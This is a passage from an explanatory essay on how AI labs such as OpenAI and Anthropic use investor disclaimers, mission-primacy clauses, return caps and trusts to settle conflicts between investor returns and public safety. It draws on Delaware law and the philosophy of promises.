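# Investor disclaimers and mission-primacy clauses in AI lab financing

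## The conflict between investors and the public, and the ways to settle it in writing

Companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence raise money from investors who expect a return, and some of them warn that their products could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, have tried to settle the conflict between investors and the public in advance, in the documents that govern and finance them. An investor disclaimer is a written warning that investors may get no return and that the company has no duty to produce one. A mission-primacy clause is a binding term that puts the company's stated mission above profit. OpenAI has used both, and a cap on profits. Anthropic has relied mainly on a corporate form that allows it to pursue a public purpose, and on a trust that elects directors.

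### Why the money comes from investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory with $1 billion in pledged donations. Within four years its leaders had concluded that donations would not be enough. The most striking AI systems used the most computing power, and when OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, it expected to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and sought investors from the start. The legal scholar Gad Weiss reports in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026) that Anthropic's first large financing round raised $124 million, when the median round of that kind was $11 million.

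Those sums now look small. Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its stock-market listing in November 2026, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A Reuters analysis in The Straits Times, *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril*, used a draft prospectus to put the company's spending commitments at more than $500 billion. Mowshowitz, using the public version, put the commitments for computing alone at roughly $800 billion. Revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Most of the money raised had not yet been spent (Mowshowitz found $131 billion still on hand), so the company needs capital largely for what it has promised to buy.

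### A profitable model that might do harm

Suppose a company worth $500 billion has finished a new model, and releasing it would add $10 billion to profits. Testers estimate a 1% chance that somebody will use the model to cause $2 trillion of damage. Stockholders can lose only the value of their shares, so their expected loss is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion, and releasing the model leaves them $5 billion better off on average. Even if the victims received everything the company owned, $1.5 trillion of the damage would go uncompensated, an expected loss to them of $15 billion.

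The numbers are invented, but they show where the conflict lies. If the risk rose above 2%, investors would also want to wait, out of self-interest. Below 0.5%, the expected profit would exceed the expected damage, though different people would still receive the profit and bear the damage. Between 0.5% and 2%, investors would expect to gain from a release whose expected damage exceeds its expected profit. Nobody can measure a new model's risk precisely enough to know which of these ranges it falls in, so much depends on who makes the estimate and what that person stands to gain.

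Economists would call the damage an externality, a cost that falls on people who took no part in the transaction. Anthropic used the term in 2023 to explain why it wanted unusual governance. It argued that customers and workers can bargain with a company over the costs they bear, while the general public has no contract that lets it do so. The company also said that most of its daily decisions involve no such conflict, since safety research depends on building advanced models and commercial success helps pay for them. That is plausible, and it means that years without a conflict would reveal little about how the terms would work in one. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University similarly told Boston 25 News, for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that the real test comes when the public benefit is costly.

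On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and release, whatever the business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A public promise is no substitute for a legal duty, because his successor could drop it and stockholders who had agreed to nothing could question his right to make it.

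### What directors owe stockholders

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where directors owe stockholders a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully on their behalf. The Delaware courts described this duty bluntly in *eBay Domestic Holdings v. Newmark* (2010). Two directors of craigslist, a website of mostly free classified advertisements, held a large majority of its shares and did not want to make more money from it. eBay owned 28.4% and had started to compete with the site. Among other measures, the directors adopted a rights plan, which makes it very expensive for anyone to acquire a large block of shares. They defended the plan as a way to protect the site's public-service culture after their deaths.

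The court rescinded the plan. It admired the directors' wish to serve communities, but said that because they had chosen a for-profit corporation and accepted millions of dollars from eBay, they had to promote the company's value for its stockholders.

That ruling is narrower than the sentence suggests. The court was applying a stricter standard reserved for defensive measures such as rights plans. Judges review ordinary decisions under the business judgment rule and do not second-guess informed directors who have no conflict of interest. In the same opinion, the court accepted that directors may give to charity or raise wages if they could rationally believe that stockholders will eventually benefit. The business judgment rule would normally cover a decision to hold back a model. As Weiss explains, a stockholder who sued would have to show bad faith or a decision so irrational that it amounted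 to waste, and the directors could point to the lawsuits, regulation and bad publicity that an unsafe product brings. Venture investors seldom sue founders anyway, because they would lose future deals if they became known for it.

Scholars dispute how far this freedom goes. Miller (2023), in *Delaware Law Requires Directors to Manage the Corporation*, argues that the state's supreme court settled the question long ago by ruling that directors may not favour other groups if doing so harms stockholders in the long term. Some scholars accept that standard but think the business judgment rule makes it practically unenforceable, except against directors who openly admit to breaking it.

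The exception matters here because a company that has publicly said its mission comes before profit has partly made that admission. The craigslist directors lost partly because they were so frank. Keeping quiet doesn't solve the problem, because managers who mislead investors about how they weigh safety against returns could be committing securities fraud.

Directors have the least freedom to consider the public interest when they sell a company for cash, because its stockholders will no longer have a stake in its future. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Boston 25 News the example of Twitter. Its directors might have thought Elon Musk was the wrong owner for a public forum, he said, but his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duty to stockholders.

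Weiss concludes that AI companies mostly do not need special legal forms to protect cautious directors. He is probably right about precautions that can pass as good business, but his own account leaves a gap. Investors in an ordinary corporation can promise not to sue over particular decisions, but such promises do not cover intentional breaches of loyalty. Directors who knowingly gave up stockholders' money for safety would therefore remain exposed to lawsuits. In the invented example, this applies to every director who holds the model back at a risk of 1% and is honest about the reason.

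### Changing the duties by contract

A limited liability company (LLC) offers a way around this. Its owners, called members, govern it through a contract called the operating agreement. Under the Delaware statute, which FindLaw reproduces, that agreement can expand, restrict or eliminate managers' duties, including fiduciary duties. The members cannot remove the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which judges read into the contract to stop one party from arbitrarily defeating the bargain. Delaware partnerships have much the same freedom, which matters because OpenAI's 2019 company was a limited partnership before its for-profit business took the form of an LLC.

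The drafting has to be exact. If an LLC agreement does not address managers' duties, they owe the traditional corporate ones, according to the law firm Morris James in *Implied Covenant of Good Faith and Fair Dealing Saves Employee's Claim*. Members who want to eliminate those duties must make the intention "plain and unambiguous", according to the firm's *Chancery Addresses Whether LLC Agreement Modified or Eliminated Fiduciary Duties*. Judges enforce waivers that meet this standard. *Delaware LLC Parties Cannot Bypass Fiduciary Waivers via Implied Covenant* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) describes a recent case, *Khan v. Warburg Pincus*, as confirming that investors cannot use the implied covenant to revive waived duties.

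Removing a manager's duty to investors allows the manager to protect the public but does not require it. An agreement meant to put safety first therefore has to replace that duty with a new obligation. Companies that want to remain corporations can instead use the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that directors must weigh along with returns.

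### Four devices

An investor disclaimer changes what investors may expect. OpenAI printed its warning in large purple boxes at the start of its investor paperwork. Anyone who signs a document with such a warning will struggle to argue later that the company promised a return. But a disclaimer contains no instructions for managers, so a company could print one and still pursue profit as hard as any other.

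A mission-primacy clause changes what managers must do. OpenAI's investors and employees agreed in 2019 that the company's obligation to its Charter, a published statement of its principles, came first "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Somebody must still judge when the mission conflicts with making money, and a good lawyer could defend many answers when the mission is as broad as making sure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity.

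A return cap limits investors' gains to a multiple of the sum they invested. OpenAI set the cap at 100 times for its first investors, so a stake of $10 million could pay out at most $1 billion, and anything further would go to the nonprofit. The cap is meant to make investors push less for reckless decisions by reducing what they could gain from them. Weiss shows with an example that it can have the opposite effect. Two people own equal halves of a company worth $100 million. A proposed safety feature has an even chance of raising that value to $120 million or lowering it to $90 million, so each half gains $2.5 million on average. If one owner's return is capped at $50 million, however, she receives $50 million in the good case and $45 million in the bad one. She loses $2.5 million on average, which gives her a financial reason to vote against the safety feature. A cap of $500 million would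 not affect her decision, and a cap of $5 million would leave her with no financial reason to vote either way.

A cap also does little to constrain investors who want something other than dividends. Weiss reports that deals that included corporate investors supplied 89.7% of the capital invested in generative AI startups in 2023. Corporate investors often invest to get early access to technology or to win a customer for their own products.

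One way to settle the conflict is to give control to people without a financial stake. Under OpenAI's 2019 rules, only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the company, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake and elects some of the company's directors. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter call people who can override investors in this way "mission guardians". The usual worry is that guardians will give in to pressure from founders, investors and employees with shares. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may do too much, because they answer to nobody who suffers from their mistakes. Weiss doubts that guardians are independent, because an investor that supplies the computing power or the next round of money has influence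 that voting rules don't show.

### Whether a clause dissolves the conflict or relocates it

A clause ends the conflict between investors and the public if it leaves no valid claim unmet, but only moves it if the same dispute comes back with other claimants, in other decisions or at a later date. Telling which has happened requires knowing who still has a valid claim after everyone has signed, who decides when the mission requires a sacrifice, and who can change the clause.

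Even if investors in the company with the risky model waive any right to the extra $5 billion, employees may hold shares and want the release as much as the investors did. The dispute may also shift from the release to the budget. Anthropic tells investors that safety work is "resource-intensive", that its returns are unclear and that it must share limited funds with computing power and talent, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. A cautious release rule is less useful if the team that tests the model is short of money.

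The dispute may instead come up at the next financing round, when new investors can ask for different terms. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would remove its return caps, and The Information linked the wider restructuring to a commitment the company had made to investors the previous autumn. At Anthropic, a large enough majority of stockholders can change or end the Trust's role, a power the company calls a failsafe and Fried and Reiter call a kill switch.

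These questions arise in documents ranging from OpenAI's first agreements with investors to those for Anthropic's listing. Anthropic submitted its prospectus confidentially to the US securities regulator in June 2026 and published it in October. The November share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News (*Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

| Year | Document | Main terms | Source |
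|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI LP's agreements with investors and employees | Disclaimer, mission-primacy clause, return cap, conflict votes only for directors without stakes | OpenAI |
| 2021 | Anthropic's first-round investment documents | A committee, forerunner of the Trust, due to elect its first director in 2023 | Anthropic |
| 2023 | Anthropic's amended charter | A special class of stock through which the Trust elects directors; the failsafe | Anthropic |
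| 2025 | OpenAI's restructuring | Conversion to a PBC, ordinary stock, continued nonprofit control, planned removal of return caps | Weiss; The Information |
| 2026 | Anthropic's prospectus | Warning of existential risk; no assurance that the company will achieve its stated purpose | Los Angeles Times |

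## OpenAI's capped-profit company and its warning to investors, 2019 to 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit collected only a fraction of the $1 billion that donors had pledged in 2015. It raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, according to a company blog post that Fortune (2024) reported. By 2018, Musk's co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever estimated that they would need $10 billion to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI describes as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

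The estimate comes from OpenAI's side of a lawsuit that Musk brought in 2024. In its reply, OpenAI (2025) attributed its need for money to its research on Dota, a competitive video game, where a general learning algorithm kept improving as researchers gave it more computing power. OpenAI has an interest in giving this account, since Musk accuses it of abandoning the charity he funded. But Musk had also concluded that the work needed a lot of money. "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it," he wrote in an email that OpenAI published.

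The founders quarreled over who would control the company that raised those billions. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted to be chief executive of a new for-profit company, with a majority of its shares and control of its board, and in September 2017 he had his wealth manager register a public benefit corporation in Delaware. The other founders refused his terms and rejected his proposal to merge OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. He left the board in February 2018.

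According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft and other backers were unwilling to donate billions of dollars and wanted an investment that could pay a return. The remaining founders therefore needed a structure that would attract investors without giving them control. They chose a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners put in money without managing it. OpenAI formed the partnership in September 2018 and announced it in March 2019. Its investors included Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm, and the charitable foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Microsoft invested $1 billion later in 2019. None of these investors could vote on how the managers ran the company.

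### From the nonprofit's board to the investors

The nonprofit kept control through OpenAI GP LLC, a small company it wholly owned, and did not need most of the profits to do so. OpenAI GP LLC was the general partner of the 2019 partnership and later managed the limited liability companies that OpenAI set up around Microsoft's larger investment of 2023. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, the later arrangement had a holding company that pooled the interests of the nonprofit, employees and investors and owned most of OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit company. Microsoft held a minority economic interest.

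| Entity | Place in the chain | Warning on its paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Inc. (December 2015) | The nonprofit, whose board controls everything below it | None, since it has no investors |
| OpenAI GP LLC | Belongs wholly to the nonprofit; general partner, later manager | None known |
| OpenAI, L.P. (September 2018; became OpenAI OpCo, LLC in January 2023) | Took the money of the first investors and of Microsoft in 2019 | The original purple box, about the general partner's duty |
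| OpenAI Global, LLC (December 2022) | The capped-profit company in which Microsoft has its stake | The longest version, including the comparison with a donation |
| Aestas, LLC (agreement restated 10 April 2023) | A company through which employees held their stakes | A shorter version, without the comparison |

*Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024), published in the journal Tax Notes, describes a slightly different chain of entities. In its version, the partnership still existed in 2024 and owned most of the company in which Microsoft had invested. Dates OpenAI gave in court show that the partnership became a limited liability company in 2023. This hardly affects the paper's argument, because the nonprofit's own company held the controlling position in both versions.

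### The warning, line by line

OpenAI Global's operating agreement opened by calling the investment high-risk and adding that "investors could lose their capital contribution and not see any return". Almost any young company could include a similar risk warning, and the warning does not take away any of the investors' rights.

OpenAI then advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Despite the unusual wording, this too is a risk warning, because investors, unlike donors, received a contractual claim on profits up to a cap. OpenAI had created the company because it could not raise billions of dollars in donations. In court, the phrase would mostly be evidence that an investor had been told to expect little.

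OpenAI gave this advice because it was uncertain "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". It was warning that investors might be paid in full and find that the money no longer buys much, whereas ordinary risk warnings concern the chance of not being paid. The same possibility weakens OpenAI's promise to the public, though OpenAI did not draw attention to this. Its plan for sharing the benefits of AGI relied partly on sending profits above the cap to the nonprofit, and those profits would also be worth little if money means little after AGI.

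The only duty in the text is in the mission-primacy clause, which gives the duty to the mission and to the Charter's principles "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". In the 2019 version, which Aprill and her co-authors transcribe, the general partner owed this duty, and OpenAI explained in its announcement that this meant the nonprofit. A charity already has a duty to pursue its purpose, so the 2019 clause mainly informed investors of an existing obligation. In the 2023 versions, "the Company" owes the duty, meaning the business itself. The wording is broader but also vaguer, because a company acts only through people and the clause doesn't name any.

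OpenAI also warned that the company might never make a profit, and that it was "under no obligation to do so". The last phrase is more than another risk warning. It is a waiver, since an investor who signs it gives up the argument that managers owed them a profit. Read strictly, the waiver leaves the mission-primacy clause with nothing to outrank. OpenAI's lawyers were probably being cautious. Delaware judges apply traditional duties unless an agreement clearly removes them, so it made sense to deny the obligation and also to rank it below the mission in case a judge found one anyway.

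The last line left the company free to reinvest all of its cash flow in research and related expenses "without any obligation to the Members". This is also a waiver, and probably the most important one in practice. If OpenAI earned $50 billion a year and paid out nothing, its investors would have no grounds for demanding a dividend. But the clause doesn't distinguish between kinds of research, so managers could spend the money on safety testing or on a more powerful model that they barely test. Many investors in a fast-growing company would choose reinvestment themselves, because it raises the price they can get for their stakes.

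### Section 6.4 and the rest of the Aestas agreement

The cover of the agreement that governs Aestas (2023) includes the last three of these lines, starting with the mission-primacy clause. Because Aestas is one step removed from the business, OpenAI's lawyers adapted the lines so that members waived any claim on OpenAI Global's reinvested cash as well as on Aestas's own. The cover then refers to Section 6.4 for "additional details". The 2019 box also referred to a Section 6.4, but in a different contract, the operating partnership's agreement.

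Section 6.4 should show how far the managers' duties had changed, but the published pages of the Aestas agreement include neither that section nor any clause on fiduciary duties, and OpenAI Global's operating agreement is not public. If Section 6.4 replaced the managers' fiduciary duties to members with a duty to the mission, a manager who sacrificed returns for safety would have a strong legal defense. If it only repeated the language on the cover, a judge might find that some traditional duties had survived. The best remaining evidence is OpenAI's 2019 statement that the partnership's "primary fiduciary obligation" was to advance the aims of the Charter. "Primary" suggests that there were other obligations, so investors might, for instance, still have been able to sue a manager who diverted money to himself.

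The public pages mostly concern what happens to members' stakes, and they gave the company wide discretion. Members could not sell without the company's consent. OpenAI GP LLC, as manager, organised or approved the occasional sales of employees' units to outside buyers, and it decided how many units people could sell, at what price and to whom. Under the standard terms, a quarter of an employee's units vested at the end of the first year and the rest vested in monthly instalments over the next three years.

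People who left the company lost the right to vote and to inspect its books. They could pay an independent accounting firm to check, at most once a year, whether they had received the distributions due to them, but the firm could tell them only yes or no. They also had 60 days to sign a general release of claims against the company and its other members, or they lost all their units, including those they had already earned. The release had exceptions, including claims over distributions that the company had failed to make through gross negligence or wilful misconduct. It is still the plainest waiver in the published pages, and it protects the company and its members even in disputes unrelated to the mission.

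Altman signed the restated text for the manager, as its chief executive. He also signed for the members, because OpenAI GP LLC held a power of attorney to sign for them. The text, which ranked the mission above the members' profits, therefore took effect without each member signing it. Investment funds commonly use such powers of attorney to avoid collecting hundreds of signatures, so this is no sign of trickery.

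### How the return cap worked

OpenAI negotiated the return cap separately with each investor. The cap for the first round was 100 times the investment, and OpenAI said in 2019 that it expected lower multiples in later rounds. At 100 times, a $1 billion investment could pay out at most $100 billion. This is a very loose limit, since an investor would have to earn 58% a year for ten years to reach it.

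Later investors had a much lower cap. In 2021 Altman described it as "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post that collects the public evidence. A filing by Musk's lawyers in his lawsuit contains more precise figures, and *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes it at length.

| Microsoft's investment | Cap | Most it could receive |
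|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (2019) | 20 times | $20 billion |
| $2 billion (2021) | 6 times | $12 billion |
| $10 billion (2023) | 6 times, rising 20% a year | $60 billion at first |
| $13 billion in total | | $92 billion |

The filing comes from OpenAI's opponents, but there is good reason to trust its figures for Microsoft's caps over the usual one. Accounts of the deal, including one from The Fletcher School, often put the cap at 100 times Microsoft's first investment. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023, disclosed at the trial, set a target return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). That is exactly the sum of the three caps, which also suggests that Microsoft hoped to earn everything they allowed.

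Microsoft's finance chief does not seem to have minded the 2019 cap. In an internal email quoted by Musk's lawyers, she called it neither "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". According to the lawyers, Microsoft also asked OpenAI to leave the 20-times figure out of its public announcement, and OpenAI agreed. The public therefore knew the multiple for the earliest investors but not for Microsoft, the largest investor.

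### What the nonprofit would have received

In 2019 OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and employees. The nonprofit's benefit depended on that expectation. According to the filing, the terms agreed in 2023 gave Microsoft 49% of profits and the nonprofit 2% until outside investors had received a total of $261 billion.

As a simplification, suppose that outside investors received all of the remaining 98% until they reached their limit, and that the nonprofit received everything afterwards. (In fact, employees would also have taken a share.) If OpenAI earned $100 billion in profits over its lifetime, the nonprofit would receive $2 billion. If profits reached $266 billion, investors would have received their full $261 billion and the nonprofit about $5 billion. If profits reached $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have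 $739 billion.

The cap did almost nothing for the public unless OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history. This was partly deliberate, because the founders worried that AGI would make a few people extremely rich. But a company can do great harm long before it has earned $266 billion. Below that amount, nearly every extra dollar of profit would go to investors or employees, so the cap did little to weaken their interest in a risky release.

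### The reported increase of 20% a year

In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged the change, according to the post on the profit cap. The court filing later supported part of the reporting, since Musk's lawyers described a 20% annual increase in the cap on Microsoft's 2023 investment. Neither the filing nor the post establishes that the first investors' cap of 100 times their investment would also rise.

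If the cap did rise by 20% a year, and if the increases compounded, the multiple after *n* years would be 100 × 1.2ⁿ, or about 249 after five years and 619 after ten. The limit on a $1 billion stake would go from $100 billion to $249 billion and then $619 billion. The limit on Microsoft's 2023 investment would have risen from $60 billion to $149 billion after five years and $372 billion after ten. If OpenAI had instead added 20% of the original cap each year, the multiple would have reached 200 after five years and 300 after ten.

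A cap that rises 20% a year is close to no cap at all, because an investment that starts below it and grows more slowly never reaches it. Larger caps for investors would also have delayed the nonprofit's share. In the simplified example, raising Microsoft's cap by $89 billion would require OpenAI to earn about $91 billion more before the nonprofit received more than its 2%.

OpenAI replaced the capped interests with conventional shares in October 2025, according to its *Our structure*. Under the reported schedule, the first investors' limit would therefore have risen at most once, to 120 times their investment.

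### Did the documents bind managers or protect the company?

Aprill and her co-authors thought that the nonprofit had carefully built a structure to give priority to its charitable purpose, and they compared it to wearing both a belt and suspenders. The nonprofit's directors owed their duties to that purpose and controlled the manager of every company below them, and the investors had signed agreements accepting this.

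They also identified a tax reason for the mission-primacy clause. A charity that goes into business with private partners can lose its tax exemption if the business serves the partners. In 2004 the US tax authority considered a university that had formed a company with a video-training firm to teach schoolteachers. Each side owned half, but the university alone approved the curriculum, the instructors and the standard for passing. The authority concluded that the venture did not endanger the university's exemption. A federal appeals court had taken a similar view of a hospital charity a year earlier, writing that it would presume a partnership served the charity's purpose if the charity kept control.

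The 2004 ruling did not apply to OpenAI's companies, but OpenAI followed the ruling's safeguards. On its tax return, the nonprofit said the partnership agreement gave its exempt purposes priority over maximising profits for the other participants. This is some of the best evidence that the clause was a real commitment, because the nonprofit had told the government about it and risked losing its tax exemption if it let investors take control.

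Not For Private Gain (2025), a group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, went further in a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its signatories included Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, and the law professor Michael Dorff. They argued that the operating agreement had changed the company's fiduciary duties to match the nonprofit's, and that the nonprofit's board had enough control to enforce them. Since attorneys general supervise charities, they could hold the board to its mission and, through the board, hold the company to it too. The signatories wanted to stop OpenAI from weakening these terms, so they had a motive to make the terms sound as strong as possible. The agreement was secret, so they also had to rely on the published warning and OpenAI's descriptions.

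The same documents can be read less favorably. Apart from the mission-primacy clause, every line of the warning either lowers investors' expectations or removes their claims, as any company's lawyers would want. The people who signed were investors and employees, who had little reason to sue for more caution. The mission was also broad enough to justify speed. According to the Charter, OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, so a manager who rushed out a model could sincerely claim to be following the Charter.

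OpenAI's conduct after 2019 gives this reading some support. The company announced that year that it would focus on developing technology rather than commercial products, and hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had created safe AGI. According to Musk's lawyers, Microsoft's board first approved $2 billion, then cut the sum to $1 billion in the hope that a smaller investment would press OpenAI to commercialise. Later, they said, Microsoft told Altman that OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to secure the next $10 billion, and OpenAI expanded the team that brought products to market. Microsoft had no vote and had accepted a cap on its returns, but OpenAI needed its money. None of this would have breached the agreements, because OpenAI could promise to put the mission first and still decide that the mission needed revenue.

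Both readings are partly right, and the hypothetical company from the previous section, with its 1% risk of a $2 trillion catastrophe, illustrates the difference. If the nonprofit's directors held the model back and investors sued over the lost profit, the investors would probably lose, whatever Section 6.4 contains, because they had agreed by contract that the mission came first and that nobody owed them a profit. The documents protected cautious directors better than an ordinary corporation's charter would.

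If the directors released the model, the investors would be content, but the people at risk would have no contract to enforce. The directors would still owe a duty to the charity, but somebody would have to bring a case and show that accepting a 1% risk betrayed a mission that also called for staying at the frontier. Aprill and her co-authors examined who could do so soon after the board dismissed and reinstated Altman in November 2023. Delaware's attorney general could act, and perhaps California's. Directors who had lost their seats might be able to sue, though the law was unclear. The tax authority would mostly care whether the money still served some charitable purpose, and much less whether it was the original one. There was also no simple test of failure, such as a missed payment from the company to the nonprofit.

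The duty to be cautious therefore depended heavily on the directors' willingness to honour it. The scholars doubted that state regulators with depleted budgets could make up for unwilling directors, although in 2025 OpenAI had to reach an agreement with both attorneys general before it could restructure.

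## Does an investor's informed consent remove the conflict?

An investor who signed OpenAI's warning and later sued over lost profits would probably have lost. There is also a good argument that, morally, the investor could not fairly complain. The company promised returns only where its mission allowed them, and the investor understood and accepted that risk before investing. The company therefore breaks no promise when it gives up profit for its mission.

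Investors' agreement to go without the money is much weaker support for the further conclusion that no conflict remains.

### What a conditional promise changes

A conditional promise differs from a promise broken for a good reason, even if the same person ends up disappointed. Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, imagines a person who has promised a lifesaving drug to one group of patients and then discovers that it would save more people elsewhere. Giving it to the larger group may be right, but Owens thinks this still wrongs the first group, because a good reason for breaking a promise does not cancel the promise. Someone who had promised the drug to nobody would feel awful about the patients who died, but would not have wronged them.

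A company that promised to maximise returns and then shelved a dangerous model would be like the person who had promised the drug. Even if shelving the model was right, the investors would have a grievance. A company with a mission-primacy clause never makes the promise in that form, so its investors don't have this grievance.

Investors could also release the company from an unconditional promise when the danger became clear, since the recipient of a promise can cancel it. In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered promises whose effects turn out very differently from what anyone foresaw. He thought probably everyone would agree that the recipient ought to grant a release, but he found it difficult to decide how far the promise still held if the recipient refused. A clause agreed in advance avoids this difficulty because investors grant the release before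 anyone knows which model will be dangerous or how much money it would make.

Riedener and Schwind argue in *The Point of Promises* that most promises are conditional. A promise, they say, has a point, which is a reason to do something for the other person's sake. Leo promises Karen a wooden ship because she collects them. If she gives up collecting and wants the ship for firewood, he no longer has to give it to her. If the promised act becomes impossible or wrong but the point survives, the promiser may owe the next best thing.

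Investors aim to make money, and they still have that aim after a company decides to shelve a model. A company that had promised returns "where the mission allows" would therefore still owe them a serious attempt to earn money in a safer way. In its warning, OpenAI denied any obligation to make a profit, which is more than the argument needs.

In *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus offered a more general reason to write such clauses. She believed that people can face real conflicts of duty, as when a doctor ought to save each of two patients who need him equally but cannot save both. According to Greenspan (1983), Marcus thought a moral code could produce such conflicts and still be a good guide, provided it included a principle that people should avoid them. A company follows that principle when it declines to promise investors something it may later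 have to deny them.

But the principle applies to all of a company's promises, not only those it makes to investors. A company could avoid every conflict by owing nothing to anybody, but then it would have no money, staff or computers.

### Promises to do wrong

Some philosophers would consider the clause unnecessary in the worst cases. Sidgwick said that a promise to do something immoral does not bind, since otherwise people could escape any duty by promising not to fulfil it. In "Wicked Promises" (1985), J. Altham compared such promises with wicked orders, which he assumed do not bind either. Seana Shiffrin argues in "Immoral, Conflicting, and Redundant Promises" (2011) that someone who promises to do something inherently immoral takes on no obligation to do it, but commits a different wrong by pretending to take one on. If they are right, investors never had a valid claim to profits from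 a plainly immoral release, whatever they signed.

Owens disagrees. If a getaway driver loses his nerve before a bank robbery and his accomplices release him from his promise, he has reason to feel relieved that he no longer has to let them down. Owens thinks this relief makes sense only if the promise bound him to some degree. Riedener and Schwind take a position in between. In their view, if Uma promises Theo that she will murder his rival for a job, she has no duty to kill anyone, but she may owe Theo help with his cover letter.

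The disagreement matters little in practice when a release is plainly wicked, since nobody in this debate thinks the driver should help rob the bank. It matters when some decent people would call a release reckless and others would accept it. Without a clause, managers who wanted to ignore the investors' claim would have to show that the release was wrong, or at least wrong enough to justify breaking a promise. The clause requires them only to decide in good faith that the release conflicts with the mission. It is therefore most useful in disputed cases, where a company is also most likely to disagree with its investors.

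### One release, before and after the clause

The invented company from earlier has a new model that would add $10 billion to profits and has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. Suppose the company also owes a supplier $5 billion for computing power, due this year whatever happens, and has only $2 billion in spare cash. If it releases the model and nothing goes wrong, it can pay the supplier and keep $7 billion. If it holds the model back, it will be $3 billion short.

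| Party | Claim before the clause | Claim after the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | That managers pursue the $10 billion unless waiting serves investors better | That managers decide honestly whether the mission requires waiting |
| Supplier | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Lenders, if there are any | Repayment with interest | Repayment with interest |
| Employees | Wages, and the investors' claim if they own shares | Wages, and the investors' new claim if they signed the clause too |
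| The public | That nobody exposes them to a 1% chance of a $2 trillion disaster for private gain | The same |

The clause works as intended for investors, who can no longer insist on the $7 billion that would be left after paying the supplier. But managers who hold the model back still have to find $3 billion to pay the supplier, and the people at risk have gained no new claim.

### The public never agreed

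A promise creates rights only for the people who take part in it, as the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart wrote in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008). An agreement between two neighbours gives them no right to flood a third neighbour's cellar, and investors likewise cannot waive the public's claim.

The public's claim on a company depends on whether the company would be withholding a benefit or doing harm. Sidgwick gives the example of a man who has promised all the money he can spare to an undeserving friend. The man now has a duty not to give it to a deserving hospital, even if he ought to have preferred the hospital before he promised. A company can similarly promise investors profits that it might otherwise have given away, as OpenAI did when it set its return caps. But a company is not free to promise investors the proceeds of endangering other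 people.

The public arguably consents to risk through its laws. If legislators set a limit on acceptable risk and a model falls within it, the company can at least point to a decision made on the public's behalf. But a gap in the law is poor evidence that the public agreed to the risk, especially when the technology is newer than the law.

Signing the clause does not by itself remove the conflict between investors and the public. Investors who sign give up their claim to the money, but the conflict ends only if the company then withholds the model. In that case, the investors have no grounds for complaint and the public gets what it was entitled to. If the company releases the model instead, the investors' consent does not excuse the release.

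### Who decides that the mission requires a sacrifice

In practice the company usually makes that decision, and investors know this when they sign. They agree to accept an honest judgement, even if they think it is wrong, but not to let managers use the mission as an excuse for a failed product or a favour to a friend.

Riedener and Schwind suggest a stricter test for honest disagreements. In one example, Rose promises to help with the baptism of Sam's daughter, for the good of the child's soul, and then becomes an atheist. They think she still owes him that help if Sam could know all her arguments against religion and reasonably continue to believe. By the same standard, investors would keep their claim if they could see the same safety tests as the company and reasonably conclude that the mission allowed the release. A contract can rule this out by giving managers the last word. In either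 case, the company's role as judge only narrows the argument, because investors can knowingly accept a judge who might be wrong.

The difficulty for the public is that the company would be judging a risk from which it expects to make $10 billion. Its managers may not even know how they would behave. The philosopher Alida Liberman thinks people may make promises when they are uncertain about outside events, but not when they are uncertain about their own resolve. So a company can reasonably promise caution without knowing what its next model will do, but its managers shouldn't promise to give up $10 billion if they doubt that they would.

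### Strict priority or balancing

A company can give its managers a strict priority, which puts the mission above profit however much profit is at stake. Or it can give them a balancing duty, which requires directors to weigh profit, the interests of affected people and the stated public benefit without ranking any of them first.

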